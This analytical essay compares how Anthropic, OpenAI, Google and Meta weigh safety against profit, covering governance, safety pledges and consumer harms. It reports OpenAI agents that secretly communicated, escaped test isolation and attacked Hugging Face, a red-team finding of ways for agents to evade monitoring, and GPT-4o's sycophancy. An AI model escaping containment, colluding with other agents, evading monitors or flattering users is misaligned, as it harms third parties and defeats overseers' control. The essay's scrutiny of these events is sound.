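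Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had to approve its structure. Its founders had to design their own safeguard, and they chose to separate voting power from financial interest. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a trust run by a group of experts who would gain the power to elect a majority of the company's board over time. The trust's one special share pays no dividends and can't be sold.

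That majority depends on a director the trust can't appoint alone. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains how the seven board seats work now that the public can buy shares. The trust elects three directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders have a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the founders' three didn't, the seventh director, someone acceptable to both sides, would cast the deciding vote.

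According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors before the listing. By that account, the trust lost its power to choose a majority without the founders' agreement when the company went public. But it hadn't been using all of that power. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and by early October it had not filled the seat. That left the board split three to three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. There is no sign that any vote divided this way, but trustees who expected to overrule management would have filled the seat sooner.

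The founders' power comes from another special share, held by a company the seven of them own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, apart from the trust's directors, and new shares can't dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares. At the $83 offer price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion, and together the seven hold roughly a tenth of the company. If they give away 80% of their equity as they have pledged, they will own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the vote.

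The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. They should work. If Amodei announces another delay and the shares fall by 10%, investors can sell or complain, but they can't vote him out. The pressure Tallarita expects would have to come through the founders' and employees' own wealth. However, the extra votes would also protect founders who had stopped caring about the mission. Zuckerberg has similar control of Meta, which has no stated duty to humanity.

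Neither the trust's power nor the founders' is entirely fixed. The founders lose their share if fewer than three of them remain in the company for 90 days, and if most of them can't agree how to use it, it follows the public shareholders' votes. The trust's share has no end date, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Earlier critics had feared that investors could, and Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. Employees now have their own class of shares, which gives them a vote on a few matters but no money.

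Employees may well protect the mission better than investors would, since many joined because of it. But they also own a lot of stock, and OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023. Anthropic's structure would give employees a formal role in a similar dispute.

The trustees have no such stake. In October they were a charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. They would probably notice if Anthropic misled its shareholders but might need help to notice that it had misjudged a model. The trust is not publicly known to have overruled Anthropic's management, whereas OpenAI's committee has asked for at least two delays.

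### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warns investors in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". It also discloses its duty to balance profit against the public's interests, so an investor who later sues it for putting safety first will have trouble claiming surprise.

The filing is much less informative about the downsides that balance might have. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, notes that the filing treats harm to workers or the public as a possible expense for Anthropic. This is in line with securities law, since a prospectus is meant to protect people who buy shares. But the longest public document about Anthropic's risks, at around 240,000 words, therefore leaves out most of the harms to anyone else. Delaware law separately requires a public benefit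 corporation to report periodically on how it has served its purpose. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts but not the results.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to the public could lead some investors to discount the stock, but any discount was hard to see. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and the company then sold the shares for $83. There may still have been a discount, since nobody can observe what an ordinary company with the same models would have fetched. Investors may also have decided that the mission would rarely cost them anything, as Altman and Amodei say they expect.

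Investors also have financial reasons to accept weak voting rights. Technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg quotes. Those with one class did slightly worse than comparable stocks. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies can demand the most power. Still, buying Anthropic's shares on these terms did not necessarily mean giving up returns for the sake of its mission.

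### Who can sue

The public can't enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose, even though that purpose is supposed to benefit them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the required interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, owning $2 million worth of shares is also enough.

Anthropic's listing therefore made its mission much easier to enforce, in principle. At its June valuation of $965 billion, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion, so few but large investors could have sued. Now about 24,000 shares at the offer price would be enough, and a charity or a group of worried employees could buy or pool that many. OpenAI Group is still private. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake of about a quarter at nearly $200 billion, so 2% of the Group would be worth around $15 billion.

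Winning would be much harder than bringing the case. A director meets the duty to balance if the decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. A director who read the safety report, thought about it for an hour and voted to release a risky model would probably pass. A shareholder would have a better chance against directors who never looked at the report, or who stood to gain personally other than through owning stock.

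The trust is also difficult for outsiders to enforce. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, but Anthropic's has a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the lawyers who drafted the trust as saying that the company and sufficiently large groups of its stockholders can enforce it. So if the trustees grew too friendly with Anthropic's managers, the right to object would belong to the company and its investors.

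The legal form is more useful for allowing directors to put the mission first than for requiring them to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the advisers' estimate of the company's value that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have turned him down. If a reckless buyer offered twice the market price for Anthropic, its directors would be legally protected if they refused for humanity's sake, though they would probably not be legally required to refuse.

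People who don't own shares need a different legal claim. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

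This approach doesn't depend on a company's mission, so it applies equally to Anthropic and Meta and, if it works, will bind companies that never promised to benefit anyone. California's courts can order a business to stop an unfair practice, but a private plaintiff must first show that it lost money or property because of that practice. The nonprofits may argue that they spent staff time on the danger, an argument California's Supreme Court has accepted from an organisation in at least one other case. They must also persuade a judge to halt a major industry over harm that has mostly not happened, which many judges would leave to legislators.

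The suit does use the labs' candour against them. Anthropic had warned investors a few weeks earlier that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. If courts punish companies for describing dangers, the companies' lawyers will advise them to say less, and the public will lose one of its better sources of information. But a company that says its product might kill everyone has little basis for objecting when someone asks a court to examine the danger.

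### How Google compares

Google also promised to be good when it went public in 2004. Its prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which, as Ortutay points out, had no legal force. Its two founders kept special shares that still give them just over half of Alphabet's votes, so if they wanted to, they could protect a cautious decision from impatient investors about as well as Anthropic's founders can.

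| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the company's directors | The Foundation | The trust and the founders | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly its two founders |
| What directors must consider | In safety decisions, only the mission; otherwise a balance | A balance of profit, the public purpose and the people affected | The interests of shareholders, with wide discretion |
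| Who outside management can stop a release | The SSC | The company's board | Alphabet's board |
| Who can enforce the mission | Attorneys general; holders of 2% of the shares | Holders of $2 million in shares | Nobody, unless the 2014 contract still applies |

The largest difference is how easily the company can remove a safeguard. Google ended the panel that watched DeepMind Health by reorganising the division. OpenAI would have to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, and the attorney general could take the company to court. Anthropic's founders also couldn't abolish the trust by memo alone.

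It is harder to show that these protections change ordinary decisions. According to the ordinary-firms argument, legal form doesn't matter, so a committee like OpenAI's would never delay a release that managers wanted. Kolter's two requests count against that prediction, but Google also delays models, sometimes for months, and publishes too little about its reasons to compare the two companies. A better comparison would use two labs with similar models and similar unfinished tests, only one of which had a committee that could block a release.

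## What happens when safety costs time or money?

Several groups have compared what many labs promise about safety with what they do, though nobody has found two labs that differ only in their committees. A company that falls short of its promises may be under commercial pressure. It may also have made a mistake, or its managers may honestly have decided that the danger is smaller, or the promise less useful, than they once thought. The company's behavior can help distinguish these explanations. Managers who made a mistake are likely to correct it once someone points it out. Managers who changed their minds can explain why, and can do so before the promise becomes expensive to keep. A lab under pressure is more likely to relax its rules quietly, just before a launch.

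### Grading the promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

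Between 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

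At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the other twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing clause on every criterion.

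| Company | Safety Index, July 2026 | White House commitments | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 83% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind (Google for the White House commitments) | C (2.01) | 77% | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 67% | 21% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | Not graded | 67% | 18% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Did not sign | 16% |

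All three rankings put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places, but they mostly reward publication. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for work a company kept private, although the companies had promised to publish only some of it. Stelling and colleagues read the frameworks without checking whether the companies followed them. They work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped write the framework of the third-placed company, G42 of Abu Dhabi. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on it until scientists agree it is safe.

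The scores are also weak evidence of how companies act when safety costs time or money. Every company in the White House study reported what its models could do, which helps to sell them. But the average score for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Strong security is expensive and customers rarely see it, so we would expect this pattern if companies neglect safety work that isn't profitable. But companies also have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, so some of those that scored zero may have protections they chose not to disclose.

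Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding. Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose to B-, from C+ in the *AI Safety Index* (2025). The reviewers seem to have given more weight to the new framework's detail and provision for outside review than to the lost promise. The panel had also gained a member, which can shift an average of so few grades. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, which is too small a change to show a real decline.

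Stelling and colleagues describe a case at xAI that is more revealing than the scores. The company's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits in cybersecurity tests, and xAI left those limits out of the final framework it published that August. It also released the model without the test results it had promised to share. The timing suggests that xAI dropped the limits because Grok 4 exceeded them, though it could have had scientific reasons.

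### OpenAI's fifth and Google's late report

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was supposed to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people, reported that the team had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it.

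The promise was less generous than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of what it had in July 2023 would be about 7% of the total a year later and about 2% after two years. OpenAI could have kept its promise with a shrinking share of its computing power, which makes its reported failure to do so harder to excuse.

Commercial pressure is the most likely explanation, because serving ChatGPT's users required the same chips. Disagreement may also have contributed. OpenAI never said publicly how it would count the 20%, and a manager could have believed that safety work on ChatGPT deserved some of it. A manager who sincerely thought so could have announced a new figure, but as far as the public record shows, OpenAI never did.

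*OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The count comes from a careers blog, and the staff of a dissolved team may continue its work elsewhere in the company. But the team no longer has a leader who can complain, as Leike did, that OpenAI has withheld computing power from it.

Google's best-known lapse would have cost much less to avoid. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report on the model's safety, although it had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for significant new models. It published a short report about three weeks later, which critics said contained little detail. Google said that the March version was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish more when the model became generally available.

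Writing a report costs almost nothing compared with training a model, so Google can't have saved much money by waiting. Competition may have led it to hurry the launch and leave the report for later. Its staff may also have sincerely thought that an experiment didn't count as a release. But the public could already use the model, and if experiments were exempt, any lab could avoid the promise by calling its products experiments.

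### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, from 2023, relied on conditions set in advance. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before it could continue. If its safety work fell behind, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models," as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes this as a commitment to pause.

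The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions since then, and not all of them eased the demands on the company. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve the tests. It also added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research. In March 2025 it added another for models that could help state weapons programs.

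The revision of May 2025 looks more suspicious. Just before applying its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. If Anthropic couldn't have met the old standard, it would have had to delay the model or break its policy. It argued that such theft wasn't the main danger, because many more people could misuse a model by tricking it than by stealing it. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

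In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, models passed most of the quick tests, while a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models appeared before it ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, it expected to need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. A study by the research organisation RAND had found that defending a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

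The new policy adds a fourth reason, which is that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if a careful lab paused alone. This resembles Amodei's case for staying in the race. Anthropic thinks a pause can hurt the mission as well as profit, which would make *m* negative in the earlier formula. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

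Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the delay lasts only while Anthropic keeps a significant lead. This resembles the leader's strategy in the 2013 race model, which is to take as many precautions as its lead allows and no more. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match their precautions before it goes ahead.

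Neither situation is likely to arise often. The race among American labs is so close that Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a significant lead, and a single careless competitor would release it from the second promise. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found similar conditions at other labs. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. If every lab waits for the others to be careful, they can all keep their promises without taking any care.

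*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the employee who led the rewrite, argues that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if its competitors made no similar commitments. The employee concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to commitments it could not later abandon. A commenter said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders think the company broke its commitments.

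The outsiders have the stronger argument. Anthropic did keep the right to revise its promise, but people had trusted the company more because they thought it would pause whatever its rivals did, and Anthropic benefited from that trust. Anthropic also had plenty of rivals already when it made the promise in 2023.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise may still be sincere. It published them at length, and it dropped the promise before having to stop anything because of it. It writes that the situation it fears, in which one lab pauses while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". A company that had honestly changed its mind would act this way, but so might one that expected the promise to become expensive. Dropping the promise didn't end Anthropic's willingness to wait, since nothing in the policy required its six-week training delay in November.

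Anthropic also committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, for highly capable models, submitting it to outside reviewers. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. These duties take staff time and may embarrass the company, but they cost far less than stopping a training run.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

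OpenAI's main safety rules are in its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that the second commits OpenAI to less.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
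|---|---|---|
| When a model reaches a critical level of danger | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges the danger and the safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group | The group has no such assignment |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI can face penalties for violating the second document but generally not for violating the first, so its strongest promises are the hardest to enforce. *Not For Private Gain* concludes that this casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to those promises.

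A less damning explanation is that a lawyer would advise any company to promise regulators no more than the law requires and to keep its more ambitious plans elsewhere. Anthropic does much the same, keeping a compliance document separate from its responsible scaling policy. Stelling and colleagues note that California's fines reach $1 million for each violation, a small sum for OpenAI, but European fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. This is still commercial pressure, though it comes from fear of being punished for breaking a promise rather than from a wish to launch sooner. Legislators who penalise companies for breaking their own rules should therefore expect companies to write weaker ones, unless the law sets a minimum.

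The Preparedness Framework had its first serious test in August 2026, when OpenAI found that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities and paused some of the model's training and testing. The pause counts in the framework's favor. But OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, so that its staff would know which safeguards to use. It hadn't done so, although the framework called for a review at least once a year and the last revision was sixteen months old. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for improvising its precautions when it needed them.

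This lapse looks more like neglect than a decision to save money, because rewriting a document is cheap. But neglect can have commercial causes too, as in the earlier example of the manager.

### The decisions before and after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had examined Astra so closely because of what its agents had done in July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating. They left their test environment, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's managers and staff had several chances to stop the tests before the attack. The account below comes mostly from Not For Private Gain, which criticizes OpenAI but draws on the company's own reports.

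| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team noticed agents in separate tests exchanging messages | Did not understand what it meant |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test | Advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Repaired the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
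| 16 July | Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack | Traced it to OpenAI's own agents and said so on 21 July |
| 18 August | Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Announced slower training, new safeguards and a revised framework |
| 28 August | The new safeguards were in preparation or in use | Restarted the largest training run |

The decision in May was probably an error. The team had no experience of agents cooperating in this way, and by OpenAI's account nobody grasped how significant the cooperation was. The decision in June is harder to classify, because the responders had noticed the danger and judged it tolerable. They may have sincerely thought the test was secure enough. Resuming on 7 July is the hardest to defend, since by then the agents had damaged one of OpenAI's own systems.

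No public evidence shows that a manager kept the tests going to meet a launch date. But stopping them would have delayed work on new models, and continuing had no visible downside at the time. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". People can get used to warnings when nothing terrible follows. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA had seen damage to its rocket seals on earlier flights and had come to accept it, and its managers were also trying to keep to a schedule. If something similar happened at OpenAI, error, honest misjudgement and commercial pressure all contributed.

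The lack of monitoring is clearer evidence of OpenAI's priorities. The company had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and had said publicly that monitoring models used inside the company was important. It later acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Running them would have taken some computing power and staff time, but not much for a test of a model's ability to hack.

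Anthropic and Meta have also lost control of tests, as OpenAI did. Their models got into other organisations' computers too, after staff accidentally left them in environments that weren't closed off. This makes simple error a more plausible explanation, because careful people at several labs evidently find such tests difficult. But those labs are also competing with each other, so haste could still be a shared cause.

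OpenAI did make some sacrifices in its response. It slowed its training, isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted what agents could reach, and added monitoring. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, it also disclosed several other incidents in September and asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. By then it had strong reasons to look responsible. California was investigating, and the Los Angeles Times reported in November that the state had sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The company restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing the slowdown and later released Astra.

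### Models the labs held back

A lab most clearly puts safety ahead of revenue when it refuses to sell a model that works. Anthropic did this with Mythos in the spring of 2026. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write programs to exploit them. The Future of Life Institute says a run could cost less than $50. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations, which could use the model to repair their software before criminals had anything similar.

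Outsiders can't calculate what withholding the model cost Anthropic. The company gave up sales to most of its customers, but it gained a great deal of publicity, won the gratitude of some large companies and made it harder for rivals to copy the model by studying its answers. The danger was also unusually easy to demonstrate, which helped managers justify the decision to investors. It would be harder to justify withholding a model that might be concealing its aims, because nobody could list the damage it would do.

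Releasing a powerful model has risks for a company too. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. After that, a lab that held back a model might have been trying to protect the public or to avoid another order. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This pause and the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested show that labs sometimes hold back models they could sell.

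On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

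Anthropic's reply is right, and it weakens the case for treating a withheld model as a sacrifice. A lab that keeps its best model for its own researchers loses subscription revenue, but the model can still help build the next one, so the lab may gain ground on its competitors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in internal tests, and no customer was using them. To reduce this danger, a lab would have to limit its own use of the model, as Anthropic has begun to do with its 14-day wait.

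Outside checks have also been weakest for internal use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed the order of external testing and internal use, so the others may have done better or worse.

### Letting assessors inside

A company that lets outsiders assess its safety gives up some control over bad news. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigate how its agents had behaved. Two researchers from the same organisations also spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the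 testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as Astra.

This is good evidence that assessors can change what a lab does. They found a gap that OpenAI's own staff had left open, and OpenAI let them publish the finding and then spent money to close the gap. Allowing the inspection may have been easy, since OpenAI was already under investigation and had little reputation left to protect on this subject. Still, it could have chosen assessors with less access or kept their findings private.

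The institute's reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers. Assessors who hope to be invited back may also soften their criticism without being asked. Anthropic's policy is meant to prevent this by requiring that reviewers have no major conflicts of interest and letting them publish their disagreements, apart from confidential details. The company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. They can recommend ways to reduce the risks they find, but the policy doesn't let them stop a release.

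## Consumer products: engagement, advertising and children

The chatbot answer that people enjoy may not be the one that helps them, and a company that earns money from their attention has a reason to prefer the one they enjoy. People who use a chatbot for homework, recipes or advice are more likely to encounter this problem than a model that hides its aims or breaks into computers, which assessors such as METR look for.

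### How a chatbot learns to flatter

In the later stages of training, a model writes many answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, such as those for whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight it gives each score shapes how the model behaves.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to spend his savings on a restaurant. One answer points out that he forgot to budget for rent, and another calls the plan inspired. Expert graders give the honest answer 0.8 for quality and the flattering answer 0.5. Users, who can click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, give them 0.4 and 0.9 for approval. If approval has a weight of *v*, an answer's total score is

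(1 − *v*) × quality + *v* × approval

The flattering answer scores higher when *v* is above 0.375. At 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.62, but at 0.4 the honest answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66. These numbers are invented, but they show how an engineer who gives users' opinions slightly more weight could unintentionally teach a model to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy.

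How a company charges affects how much it gains from keeping people talking. Suppose an hour of conversation costs 5 cents in computing. If a free user sees ten ads in that hour, each worth 1 cent, the company makes 5 cents. An extra hour with a subscriber who pays $8 a month and sees no ads costs the company 5 cents, but if that hour makes her one percentage point more likely to renew for another month, it also adds 8 cents in expected revenue. Subscriptions can therefore reward emotional attachment too.

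### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations about going hungry at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

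OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked useful separately, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Only the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, had doubts. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, though none identified the problem as flattery. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but the company did not require models to pass a test for it before release. It gave the trial users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

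By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognized that there was a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, which has a section against sycophancy.

OpenAI wrote the fullest account of the episode, so it may have left out awkward details. But it admits that it overrode the only people who had sensed the problem, and it calls the release "the wrong call". It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so holding this one back for a few weeks would probably have done it little harm. OpenAI could measure approval but not its testers' feeling that something was wrong, so this looks more like a case of the multitask problem, in which people neglect what they can't measure, than a decision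 to sacrifice users for money.

The company's response was also consistent with a mistake. It withdrew the update within days and promised to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch, even when trial results look good. However, users were already complaining loudly, so withdrawing the update protected the business too.

OpenAI faced a harder decision that August, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and many people missed the old model's warmth. Within days, it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI may have been respecting their wishes or afraid of losing them. Either way, the episode shows that a company can profit from users' attachment to a chatbot through subscriptions, without advertising.

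### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

Meta's own written rules permitted its worst known lapse, which makes it harder to blame on a badly chosen metric. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the Reuters report as published by Global News, the document allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, to invent medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* adds that the 200-page document defined acceptable outputs for the people who built and trained the chatbots, though these outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

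Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on children, which it called an error, after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley complained in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) that the company had retracted the rules only after they came to light. Senator Edward Markey, who wanted Meta to bar minors from its chatbots, cited the Reuters report that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

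Social media companies often defend themselves by saying that users wrote the offending posts, but Meta's chatbots were producing troubling material themselves. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford quoted in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), distinguishes between letting a user post such material and producing it.

The reporting doesn't show that Meta wanted such conversations, or that anyone defended the rules because they would raise revenue, and reviewers can miss a few lines in 200 pages. But a ban on flirting with children would have cost Meta almost nothing. If its reviewers noticed the passages and let them stand, that is stronger evidence that Meta gives the public very little weight than a decision with billions of dollars at stake would be. If they missed the passages, the company was careless with a product it offered to teenagers.

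Two weeks after the report, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version. Meta gave up some of teenagers' attention by doing this, but by then it faced angry senators and a series of lawsuits over children's safety.

The largest of those cases concerned Facebook and Instagram, not chatbots. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add stronger protections for children, settling claims by nearly every state. The payment equals about four weeks of Meta's advertising revenue. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, as we would expect, since the settlement's requirements do not apply to them.

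### What nine states allege against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names the for-profit company, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and Sam Altman as defendants. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* reports that the state alleges negligence, a defective product and deceptive trade practices. The state is seeking penalties and an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that OpenAI and Altman "have chosen profit over public safety".

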